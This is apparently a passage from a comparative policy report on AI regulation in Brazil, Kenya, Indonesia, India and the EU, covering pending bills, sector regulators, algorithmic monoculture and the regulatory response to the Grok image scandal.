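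In June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text, according to Lins. The deal he wanted with the Senate matters because the Chamber must send any changes back there. By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, the bill was still under discussion with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

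The delay continued after the elections. The Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets, which Motta celebrated on 3 December in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, but it had still not voted on Bill 2338. The election calendar can no longer be the main obstacle, which leaves the disagreements over the text.

Some deputies are pursuing separate bills on parts of AI regulation. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on the rights of AI consumers. It includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If such bills advance one by one, Brazil could end up with several partial AI laws and still have no coordinator.

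### What regulators have done without the law

The ANPD began working on AI regulation on its own initiative. It published two analyses of the AI bill in 2023 and proposed changes to the Senate text in May 2024 (ANPD, 2024). It can also apply the data protection law whenever an AI system processes personal data. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, and it lifted the order about two months later after the company agreed to changes.

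The ANPD's main experiment is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under its supervision. TozziniFreire reports that the ANPD chose three companies, one working on the security of AI agents, one on real-time railway management and one on medical AI. The first cycle began in March 2026 and dealt mainly with setting up the tests and identifying problems, including a need for better communication between the companies and the University of São Paulo's AI centre. The sandbox can teach ANPD staff how these systems work, but they will learn little from three volunteers about companies that would rather avoid supervision.

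Other public bodies have gone further in their own fields:

- **Medicine.** The Federal Council of Medicine's resolution, in force since 26 August 2026, forbids AI systems to communicate a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision directly to a patient. Medical institutions that develop or buy AI must set up internal processes to ensure its safety and quality.
- **Telecoms.** Anatel put its eight AI principles into a binding regulation in April 2025. They include reliability, non-discrimination and explainability, and apply to uses such as network management, customer service and fraud detection.
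- **Securities.** In July 2026 the securities commission, the CVM, created a financial technology division that will help to set guidelines for advanced computing tools. This is a change inside the regulator and puts no new duty on brokers.
- **Elections.** Startupi notes that companies had to adapt to strict and immediate requirements from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign.

TozziniFreire's overview lists no AI measure by the Central Bank or Anvisa, two of the regulators that Bill 2338 would rely on most. The Central Bank has general powers over banks and Anvisa has them over medical devices, so both fields are already regulated. But a regulator with expertise in its field will not necessarily write AI rules early.

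The medical council's rule shows what a specialist can add. A legislator writing for every sector would be unlikely to think of banning a chatbot from telling a patient about a tumour, and the council did not need an AI statute to impose the ban. India's medical research council has only been able to advise. Anatel's principles are binding, like the medical council's rule, but they are much less specific than the duties in TRAI's draft, and an operator cannot work out what to test from "fairness" alone.

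The sector-specific part of a hybrid regime and some coordination can therefore start without a statute, since public bodies can agree to share information and plan rules together. But such agreements do not give the ANPD power to write general AI rules that bind the Central Bank or Anatel, or to supervise a company's AI for reasons unrelated to personal data.

An applicant rejected by the supermarket's recruitment tool can already use Brazil's data protection law to request a review of a decision made solely by a machine, but the law does not require a person to carry out the review. Even this right may not apply if a manager formally approves the machine's ranking. Bill 2338 would cover recommendations as well as decisions, add a right to human review and require an impact assessment before the supermarket used the tool. The supermarket has no sector regulator that could impose these duties.

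## The case for policy first and statute later, in Kenya and Indonesia

Many lawyers and officials in Kenya and Indonesia would prefer the government to settle its aims, its ethical rules and what each ministry will do before the legislature writes an AI law. Brazil's senators took the opposite approach, approving detailed rules before most of the regulators who would enforce them had done much to supervise AI.

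In Kenya, a senator introduced a comprehensive AI bill in February 2026, before the national AI policy was finished, and a Senate committee has since advised the Senate to drop the bill. Indonesia's government is starting with two presidential regulations, one setting out an AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, and leaving a statute for later.

### Why settle policy first

A legislator who wants to restrict dangerous uses of AI has to know which uses are common in the country and what harm they do. *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya’s Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, a commentary from CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi, criticises the Kenyan bill for having no clear criteria for sorting systems by risk and taking little account of how Kenyans already use AI. It argues that a finished national policy would ideally have supplied that foundation.

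Mistakes in a policy are also easier to correct. A ministry can rewrite a guideline in weeks, whereas changing an Act takes another vote in Parliament. A new agency also soon has staff and a budget that are hard to take away. *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* (Gichana, 2026) adds that countries are converging on flexible principles and that Kenya's bill goes against the trend. That trend was doubtful even in March, when the article appeared, because South Korea's comprehensive statute had taken effect in January and Vietnam's took effect that month.

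The EU is a better precedent for putting policy before statute. Its expert group published non-binding ethics guidelines in April 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act and five years before legislators adopted it. A country that copies the Act without similar preparation skips this stage.

### Kenya's strategy and its unfinished policy

Kenya's government launched a national AI strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. The government wants Kenya to become a regional leader in AI research and use, according to OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026). EY (2026) notes that the strategy acknowledges that Kenya has no dedicated legal framework for AI and envisages a gradual move towards structured regulation as more of the economy adopts the technology.

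Kenya's ministry responsible for information and communications technology (ICT) began work on a more detailed policy in November 2025 and planned to finish by June 2026 (Chepkorir, *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*, 2026). It missed that date and opened a two-week public consultation on a draft on 21 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*, 2026).

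The Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the policy's aims as innovation, infrastructure, skills, sustainable development and "strategic autonomy". *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* (Ogada, 2026) describes new safeguards for citizens' data alongside plans for wider use of AI in banking, health care, education, farming and public services.

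The draft also covers technologies such as blockchain, robotics and quantum computing. Khusoko (2026) explains that a technology qualifies if it meets at least two of four tests:

- it is evolving rapidly;
- it can combine with other technologies;
- existing law has gaps in dealing with it;
- it raises unresolved risks, for example to ethics or safety.

Most new digital products could probably meet two of these. The broad scope may save the ministry from writing a separate policy for each invention, but it makes the document a less precise guide to what an AI law should contain.

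The draft may not lead to a horizontal AI law. Issaias and Khaoma (2026), two lawyers at Bowmans, point out in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* that the draft proposes a roadmap for reforming existing laws. Kenya could then end up with AI provisions in its data protection, consumer and sector laws, much as India's Guidelines committee recommended for India. Advising Kenya to settle its policy before legislating could therefore mean either postponing a horizontal law or deciding against one.

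The processes also need to be consistent with each other. *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (Kambua, 2026) notes that Kenya was working on a strategy, a policy and a bill at the same time. CIPESA, which works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa, asked the drafters in August for closer alignment with African and international frameworks and stronger protection of human rights.

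### What the Artificial Intelligence Bill would do

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, followed earlier attempts to govern AI. CIPIT recounts that a proposed Robotics and AI Society Bill made no progress, and that Marianne Kitany, a member of the National Assembly, introduced a motion in 2025 calling for a comprehensive AI framework. The 2026 bill, sponsored by Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, was closer to the EU's model. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes it as borrowing heavily from the AI Act.

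According to the Senate's summary of the bill, Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), an independent AI Commissioner would enforce the law. The Public Service Commission would nominate three candidates, and the President would appoint one with Parliament's approval. The commissioner could inspect premises and systems, demand information, summon witnesses and impose fines.

The President could dismiss the commissioner for incompetence or misconduct on a cabinet secretary's recommendation, which would weaken the commissioner's independence. The Public Service Commission would investigate complaints first, but Parliament, which has to approve the appointment, would apparently have no vote on the removal. Since the law would also cover ministries' own AI, the commissioner might have to investigate a government that could dismiss them.

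Suppose a startup in Nairobi adapts an open-source model to help a lender decide which farmers should get credit.

1. **Classification.** The commissioner would place the system in one of four classes: unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. The high-risk class is for systems used in critical sectors, including finance and agriculture, so this one would probably qualify.
2. **Assessment.** Before using the system, the startup and the lender would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights, and take steps to reduce the risks.
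3. **Records and disclosure.** They would keep the datasets and documentation. They would also disclose what the system is for, how much of the process it automates and what they have done about bias.
4. **Registration.** The commissioner would list the system in a public register of high-risk AI.
5. **Human oversight.** A qualified person would have to be able to override the system in critical decisions, which later regulations would define.
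6. **Jobs.** If the system affected employment, for example by replacing loan officers, the startup would assess the likely job losses and take measures such as retraining.

The register would include systems used by county governments, and the commissioner would review impact assessments for public-sector AI. These provisions would cover welfare offices, public schools and police forces, which sector regulators in India mostly do not supervise.

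The high-risk class could be very large. The EU lists particular uses, such as scoring an individual's credit, but the Senate's digest describes the class by sector. That could include a chatbot that tells farmers when to plant maize, because it is "used in" agriculture. The bill's definition is narrower because it requires "significant risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, or societal welfare", as quoted in the law firm Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*. But the bill leaves the details to regulations that a cabinet secretary would write after the Act passed. Until those regulations were written, the maker would not know whether the chatbot was high-risk, which supports CIPIT's complaint about missing criteria.

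The bill has two levels of criminal penalty:

- **Up to 5 million shillings (about US$39,000), two years in prison, or both.** This applies to using a system in the unacceptable class, using a high-risk system without the required assessment, failing to assess effects on jobs, and harmful deepfakes made without the person's explicit consent. It also applies to breaking the conditions of a supervised test and to harmful misuse of AI in the public sector.
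- **Up to 1 million shillings, six months in prison, or both.** This applies to failing to make the required disclosures, obstructing the commissioner, and breaking the commissioner's ethical guidelines in a way that leads to bias, discrimination or harm.

Directors who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. In the press, Ngugi mentions a separate AI Authority and fines based on turnover, but neither appears in the Senate's digest of the bill.

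The offence of breaking ethical guidelines would turn soft law into criminal law. The commissioner, rather than Parliament, would write the guidelines, so a small firm could be prosecuted under guidelines that did not exist when Parliament voted. Supporters of policy first have a strong objection to this offence, because ethical guidelines usually contain words such as "fairness" that people can reasonably interpret in several ways.

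The bill would also let the commissioner delegate any power under the Act to a regulator established by statute, on conditions the commissioner sets. The Central Bank of Kenya could therefore have supervised the lender's credit model under a law covering all sectors, as in Brazil's hybrid regime. But Brazil's bill gives sector regulators their role directly, whereas Kenya's would let the commissioner decide whether to give them one. Sector regulators would have no reserved seat on the commissioner's advisory committee, although the data protection commissioner would.

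### The sponsor's case for a single regulator

Senator Karen Nyamu says that Kenya's existing laws have gaps because of their age. "When those laws were enacted, no one saw the impact of the future," she told a radio interviewer, as quoted by The Standard. She also denied that the bill was political or would limit the use of AI. Nyarangi (2026), in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, names two of the laws, the Data Protection Act and the Science, Technology and Innovation Act, and explains that the new office was meant to fill their gaps.

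The argument is strongest where AI causes harm without misusing anyone's personal data. If a farming app recommends the wrong pesticide, a data protection regulator may have no reason to get involved. A single commissioner could investigate both the app and a hospital's diagnostic tool, and people would know where to complain.

The case is weaker for the farmer's loan, because Kenya's Data Protection Act already gives people rights against decisions made solely by automated means and requires organisations to assess risky processing of personal data before they begin it. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner also published its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. CIPIT asks whether an existing body such as this office could take on the proposed commissioner's work. That would keep one enforcer for AI without creating another agency.

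A briefing from the University of Nairobi, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026), similarly objects that the bill adds a layer of regulation without properly explaining how it relates to existing laws. But the briefing credits the provisions on jobs with recognising that automation is an immediate threat to routine work in Kenya.

Some of the pressure for faster action came from inside the government. Raymond Omollo, the senior civil servant for internal security, warned of rising cyberattacks and of AI-aided manipulation of public opinion before the next general election. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, reads the bill, the strategy and changes to cybercrime law as signs that the state did not want to wait for a crisis. On 6 February the High Court also issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened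 privacy and equality.

An election deadline is a good reason to act on deepfakes, but not to rush rules for crop advice or medical software. Nyamu's bill combined all of these rules, so people who opposed the broader ones also had reason to oppose the deepfake rules.

### The committee's advice to wait

The bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026 and went to the Senate's ICT committee, which took public comments until 5 May (Ngugi, 2026, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*). A week before the first reading, a Senate motion had called for the ministry to develop an AI policy (Mzalendo, 2026, *Senate Hansard*). Senators could thus consider from the start whether the policy or the statute should come first, and the ministry had already been drafting its policy for four months.

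By mid-October the committee had rejected the bill. According to Ngugi, it objected that heavy fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would together push local developers out of a young market. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee also recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that AI legislation wait for a national policy.

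The fines alone are not a convincing reason to reject the bill. Kenya's Data Protection Act already allows administrative fines of up to 5 million shillings or 1% of a company's turnover, whichever is lower, and prison terms of up to ten years for some offences. Startups that handle personal data already face these risks. But a fine of US$39,000 could close a small company and would barely affect a large foreign developer, so the bill's penalties would have hurt small companies most, as the committee feared.

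The number of duties is a better reason. A firm with five employees would have to assess risks, effects on human rights and possibly effects on jobs, and a mistake in any of these assessments could lead to prosecution. The committee could have addressed this with amendments, for example by removing the prison terms or exempting small firms from some of the paperwork. But such amendments would not have answered its other objection, because they do not help if Kenya has not decided which uses of AI to restrict or which regulator should restrict them.

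The full Senate has not defeated the bill. On 7 August, *The Senate Bills Tracker* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026) listed it at second reading, with no committee report. The tracker marks a mining bill, also sponsored by Nyamu, as defeated in a vote three days earlier. As of 10 August, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) by Mzalendo, which monitors Kenya's Parliament, listed no vote on the AI bill.

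The committee's later recommendation makes passage unlikely, but the Senate would still have to decide whether to follow it. *Kenya Senate Defers Motion to Annul Six Gambling Regulations* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Senate has adjourned until February 2027, so it cannot decide soon. Kenya's next general election is due in August 2027, and unfinished bills lapse at the end of a Parliament's term. If senators revived the bill, they would have about half a year to get it through both the Senate and the National Assembly.

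### Indonesia's two presidential regulations

Indonesia has been writing AI policy for longer than Kenya. It published a national strategy for 2020–2045 in August 2020. In December 2023 its communications minister issued a circular on AI ethics that carries no penalties. In August 2025 the ministry released a white paper on a new AI roadmap for public comment. Officials hoped to turn the roadmap and a set of ethical rules into presidential regulations that year.

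A presidential regulation is stronger than a circular because it is law that ministries must follow. The President can issue one without a vote in parliament, but it ranks below a statute. Under Indonesia's 2011 law on lawmaking, only statutes and regional regulations can create criminal penalties, so the two regulations could not include the prison penalties for company directors that Kenya's bill proposed. Prosecutors would have to rely on existing statutes, such as those on electronic transactions and data protection.

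The roadmap is aimed at the government itself. *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) describes a plan for ministries and regional governments to adopt AI from 2026 to 2029, especially in the President's priority programmes, which include a US$15 billion free meals scheme. Any sector regulator would find it hard to supervise AI in such a scheme, but a presidential regulation can directly bind the officials who run it, so it is a sensible way to control the government's own AI.

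The roadmap's stated aim, however, is economic growth through the development and use of AI. If a ministry used a faulty system to choose which schools received meals first, children could miss meals even though the ministry had met its target for adopting AI. Protection against this would have to come from the ethics regulation or from existing law. Indonesia's data protection law lets people object to some decisions made solely by automated means, but that right belongs to individuals, so a school passed over by the system could not use it.

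Officials describe the regulations as a way to encourage AI as well as control it. In June the ministry said they were meant to promote productive use (Antara News, *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology*, 2026). Earlier that month the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, had stressed the urgent need for AI-specific rules (Antara News, *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia*, 2026).

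Despite that urgency, the government was still preparing both texts in July. In September the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said the roadmap would cover five years to keep up with changes in technology, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). The plan described in June had covered only 2026 to 2029. At the end of October, Patria still wanted to map developments before regulating, Antara News reported.

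There is no confirmation that President Prabowo Subianto has signed either regulation. If the roadmap takes effect in 2027, much of the period it was originally meant to cover will already have passed. Meanwhile, other parts of the government have started their own work. The Ministry of Creative Economy is drafting guidelines for the industries it oversees, according to Antara News' *Indonesia drafts AI guidelines for creative economy sectors* (2026). Ministries that draft their own guidelines before the ethics regulation is ready may have to revise them to fit it.

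### Why decrees may not be enough

The government intends to follow the two regulations with a statute. The Jakarta Post's September editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that relying only on executive orders and administrative decrees was "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential".

This view has good legal grounds. A future president could repeal or weaken the regulations without asking parliament, so companies and citizens could not rely on them to last. Parliament would also have had no formal role in deciding which uses of AI by the state are acceptable. A roadmap addressed to ministries would do little for someone harmed by a private company's system.

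When Patria spoke in October 2026, Indonesia had no AI statute, and officials had not announced that any decrees had been issued. This weakens the argument for putting decrees first, which is that they are quick to issue and can protect people while parliament debates. Between the release of Indonesia's white paper in August 2025 and Patria's remarks, Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law, the law took effect, and the prime minister issued its list of high-risk systems.

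### Whether policy leads to law

| Jurisdiction | Early national policy | General AI law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Ethics guidelines (April 2019) | Adopted in 2024 |
| Vietnam | AI strategy (January 2021) | Adopted in December 2025 |
| Brazil | AI strategy (April 2021) | Senate approved a bill in December 2024; not yet law |
| Indonesia | AI strategy (August 2020) | None; two presidential regulations in preparation |
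| Kenya | AI strategy (March 2025) | None; committee advised against the bill |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025) | None; minister promised a law in October 2026 |

The EU and Vietnam each took about five years to get from an early policy to a law. By that measure, Kenya is not late, because it published its strategy less than two years ago, but Indonesia is, because its strategy came out before Vietnam's. The comparison suggests that publishing a strategy is not enough to keep a government working toward a law. It doesn't show that policies cause laws, because a government that cares about AI is likely to write both.

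Waiting has had one clear benefit. If Kenya had copied the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2025, it would have adopted rules that the EU then postponed and amended. Kenya can now study the revised version and, after December 2027, see what compliance costs European companies.

Governments also need to use the time before a statute to learn about AI's effects, because they won't learn much from drafting alone. They could record failures, test products with companies and find out which systems their own ministries have bought. Little of this needs a new statute. Kenya's Capital Markets Authority has run a sandbox for financial technology since 2019, and Brazil's data protection authority started one for AI without waiting for Congress.

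Waiting harms people who have no part in the debate. A Kenyan farmer who is refused a loan can use data protection law, but nobody has to list the lender's system in a public register or check its effects beyond personal data. Delay can also have lasting effects. The EU's postponement, for example, gave companies more time to launch systems under its exemption for products that predate the rules. A Kenyan or Indonesian legislature that acts in 2029 will face the same demands to exempt systems already in use, and many more systems will be in use by then.

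The case for waiting therefore depends largely on whether the wait will end. Kenya's committee wants legislation to follow a policy that has already missed its June 2026 target, and Indonesia's statute is meant to follow regulations that officials first hoped to finish in 2025. Each delay in the policy or regulations delays the law. Legislators could avoid this by setting a date to go ahead regardless, or by passing the less disputed parts first. Kenya's Senate could, for example, pass the public register in Nyamu's bill on its own and apply it only to AI used by national and county governments. That would put little burden on startups and give the people writing the policy a list of systems the state already uses.

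## Harms that no single sector regulator sees

If a bank's loan model fails, the banking regulator is responsible, and both sides of the debate accept that. They disagree about harms that extend beyond any one regulator's field. Supporters of a horizontal law say sector regulators will miss these harms, but they have three different problems in mind:

- A use of AI, such as hiring or deciding welfare claims, may have no regulator.
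- Several sectors may rely on the same faulty component. Each regulator then sees only the damage in its own sector.
- A harm may be small in every sector but large in total, so that each regulator reasonably decides its own share isn't worth an investigation.

Residual competence, which Brazil's bill would give to the ANPD, helps with AI uses that have no regulator. It would not expose a flaw in a score that banks and insurers both use, because both already have regulators. Somebody would have to compare results across sectors to find that flaw.

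### One score in four sectors

Suppose a company sells a reliability score to lenders, insurers, employers and landlords, and a million suitable people each apply once in all four sectors. In each sector, 2% of them are rejected because their score is too low.

If the four errors were independent, the chance of being wrongly rejected all four times would be 0.02⁴, or 0.16 people in a million. If the score makes the same mistake about the same person every time, the chance is 0.02, or 20,000 people in a million.

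| Per million suitable people | Independent errors | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in each sector | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful rejection | 77,632 | 20,000 |
| People with four wrongful rejections | 0.16 | 20,000 |

Suppose lenders, insurers, employers and landlords each wrongly reject 2% of applicants. If they use separate scores, the errors fall mostly on different people. If they all use one shared score, fewer people are harmed, but each of them loses a loan, an insurance policy, a job and a home. A banking regulator that checked only loans would find a 2% error rate in both cases and could not tell them apart.

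In the column for independent errors, nearly 8% of people are wrongly rejected at least once, although no regulator sees a rate above 2%. If each regulator investigated only when its rate reached 3%, none would investigate any of the 80,000 wrongful rejections.

Real systems usually fall between the two columns, because lenders and employers add their own data and choose their own cut-offs. Suppose that after one wrongful rejection, each further application had a 50% chance of the same mistake. Then 2,500 people in a million would be wrongly rejected everywhere, more than 15,000 times the number if errors were independent.

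### What studies of shared algorithms have found

Economists and computer scientists call heavy reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that it can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each member on its own. If employers all use the same algorithm, they all miss the same good candidates, whom one of them may have hired if they had judged applicants differently. A regulator that inspected employers one at a time could therefore approve all of them and overlook the problem.

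*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It draws on records of about 4.2 million job applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position then determined whether to recommend them. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, only about 3% of people would have got none. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got none, which is also more than chance would predict.

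For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large American companies, which did not all share one screening system. The pattern of rejections there was what you would expect if each company had decided independently. This makes it more likely that the shared vendor caused the pattern in the first dataset, although the two datasets differ in other ways, including the kinds of job.

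The rejections in the records are not necessarily errors, since some applicants may have been unsuited to every job they applied for. When the vendor ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant was also recommended by at least 52. This result gives some support to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply that gives reasons to doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. But few people can apply for hundreds of jobs. In a simulation of more realistic behaviour, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

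All of this evidence comes from hiring, so it does not establish how often the same person's loan, insurance and rental applications fail together. Systems built on the same general-purpose model do not necessarily share errors either. Bommasani (2022) tested such systems in *Picking on the Same Person* and got mixed results, which depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

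The hiring data also show that a central authority would miss some harms if it looked only at a vendor's overall figures. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test for discrimination. But 10.6% of individual positions failed that test for Black applicants, and almost a third of Black applicants had applied for at least one of those positions.

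The EU's AI Act would deal with part of the shared-score problem, because the provider of a high-risk system has to monitor it across all customers. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention renting, and the only insurance it covers is life and health insurance. The Act also does not specifically require anyone to count the people whom every customer rejects. A provider could meet an acceptable error rate in each use without anyone noticing that the errors fell on the same people.

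### Telangana's ration cards

Welfare is the clearest example of a use with no sector regulator. The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to combine residents' records from several government databases and assess whether they qualify for benefits. The system goes wrong when it attaches one person's record to another. According to an Al Jazeera investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, a woman named Maher Bee could not get subsidised food because the algorithm had wrongly tagged her family as owning a car.

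Telangana has cancelled about two million ration cards since 2016, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Some of these cancellations may have been correct, because the cards were duplicates or belonged to households that no longer qualified. Amnesty International (2024) estimates that thousands of families lost vital benefits through errors in the system.

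Telangana's officials could have visited households before cancelling their cards, but no outside regulator was responsible for checking that they did, and India had no data protection Act until 2023. On 27 April 2022, about six years after the central government directive that led to the cancellations, the Supreme Court ordered the state to verify the cancelled cards in the field. The News Minute reports that the state had applied 17 criteria, and that the petitioner's lawyer complained that cardholders had no chance to respond before the cancellations.

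Individual cases took even longer. In November 2023 the state's High Court found two women eligible for food, but they were still waiting for new cards when The Reporters' Collective described their case. In July 2025 the state began distributing more than 560,000 new cards, according to South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025). It is unclear from that total how many went to households that had wrongly lost their old ones.

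A senior official defended the system to Al Jazeera by saying that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This may well be true, and it is a fair reason to automate, but it does not justify cutting off a household's food before anyone has asked whether it owns the car.

Under a law like the EU's, officials would have had to assess the software's effects on people's rights before first using it. Such an assessment should catch mistakes like a false match between a poor family and a car. But the most useful safeguard, telling people and hearing their side before cancelling a card, does not require an AI law. An AI law could still have required checks before the first cancellation instead of leaving them to a court years later.

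### Automated refusals at Brazil's INSS

Brazil's social security agency, the INSS, began automating decisions in September 2017, starting with old-age pensions for urban workers. Its software compares a claim with government records and then grants it, refuses it or asks for documents. The system instantly rejected a retirement claim from Josélia de Brito, a former sugarcane worker, because it identified her as a man, according to Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025).

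Automated refusals grew much faster than automated approvals. In its *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), the federal comptroller's office (CGU) counted 204,275 automated refusals in 2021 and 869,558 in 2022, more than four times as many. Automated approvals rose by 59% over the same period, to 455,829. The auditors warned that some of the new rules could cause wrongful refusals.

The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the federal government, later found that 10.94% of automated refusals between January and May 2024 were wrong, compared with 13.2% of refusals by staff in 2023, according to a Folhapress report carried by Anota Manaus. The comparison is imperfect because the years differ and staff handle the harder cases, but it provides no evidence that staff would have made fewer mistakes.

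The INSS's internal auditors counted 280,231 automated refusals for six types of benefit in the first half of 2025 (*Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios*, 2026). At the TCU's error rate, roughly 31,000 of those would have been wrong. The auditors examined 261 refusals and traced 110 to answers on the form that conflicted with the claimant's own documents or with government records. They blamed poor communication with claimants, and found that the INSS had explained its automated results so badly that it breached Brazil's data protection and freedom of information laws.

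Several public bodies could act, and the auditors did so repeatedly:

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | CGU | First audit, three years after automation began; found no prior assessment of risks |
| October 2023 | CGU | Second audit; recommended that the INSS review rules that put claimants' rights at risk |
| 2025 | TCU | Gave the INSS 180 days to stop deciding claims without recording them in its task system |
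| January 2026 | INSS internal auditors | Found that managers had concentrated on expanding automation without improving its quality |
| June 2026 | TCU | Gave the INSS 180 days to tell people about problems that may be lowering their benefits |

The first TCU deadline expired in September 2025, according to Correio da Manhã (2025). Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) explains that the June ruling concerns automated approvals, where claimants may receive less than they are owed. The deadline set by that ruling falls no earlier than 7 December 2026.

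Public auditors get little attention in the debate over sectoral and horizontal oversight, but they can investigate a welfare agency without waiting for an AI law. Brazil's auditors have produced better figures than most AI regulators. However, auditors investigate late and examine only samples, so a claimant whose refusal is not in the sample still has to appeal, apply again or go to court.

An AI law might have missed much of this automation. The INSS's main tool follows rules that staff set in advance, while a separate tool uses machine learning to find claims suitable for automation. The CGU left the machine-learning tool out of its 2023 audit because the tool was still at an early stage. The EU's AI Act generally does not count software that only carries out rules written by people as AI. If Brazil adopted a similar definition, hundreds of thousands of refusals could fall outside the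 law, even though an automated refusal does the same damage whatever technology produces it.

Brazil's bill might miss the INSS for a second reason, since the Senate's text limits the ANPD's residual power to economic activities.

### The Grok images of January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X discovered that if they posted a photograph of a real woman or child, X's chatbot, Grok, would undress or sexualise the person on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Because the same product caused the same harm in many countries at once, the case is an unusually good test of their laws.

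| Jurisdiction | Authority | Law used | First formal step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | MeitY | IT Act (2000) and IT Rules (2021) | 2 January: notice to X | Reports of over 600 deleted accounts and 3,500 blocked posts |
| Indonesia | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | National rules for online services | 10 January: blocked Grok | X restricted image editing; block still in place in late January |
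| Brazil | ANPD, federal prosecutors and consumer secretariat | Data protection law, among others | 20 January: joint recommendation | X's response judged insufficient; stricter demands on 11 February |
| Kenya | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| European Union | European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January: formal investigation | Still open on 3 December |

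India acted first. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told X to take the content down and report on its actions within 72 hours (The Herald, 2026). Removing the posts helps the people shown in them but does not change the tool that made them.

Indonesia went further and blocked the whole Grok chatbot. Marketing-Interactive quoted the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, as calling sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. X then limited Grok's image editing and began talks about restoring access, according to the OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Pornography Concerns* (2026). Later in January, the government was still threatening a permanent ban.

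Brazil had no AI statute, but three public bodies combined their powers. The complaint to the ANPD, made under data protection law, was that Grok edited photos without any effective check on consent or age, according to a document on gov.br. On 11 February the three bodies decided that X had not shown that its measures worked, according to Digital Policy Alert. They ordered X to stop Grok from producing such images and gave it five days to comply or face legal action and fines, TRT World reported. The order applied to the system itself, whereas India had demanded removals.

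No Kenyan authority is confirmed to have issued an order or opened an investigation. Kenya had relevant law, since photographs of identifiable people are personal data and its cybercrime law covers both child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images. Having an applicable law is evidently not enough for a government to use it against a foreign company.

The EU used its platform law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials said they would examine whether X had assessed and reduced these risks before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

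It is hard to say which government prompted X to limit explicit images. DW reported that X announced the limits in mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations. Brazil's recommendation and the EU's investigation came later. In June, *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and politicians without their consent.

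### Would an AI law have changed the outcome?

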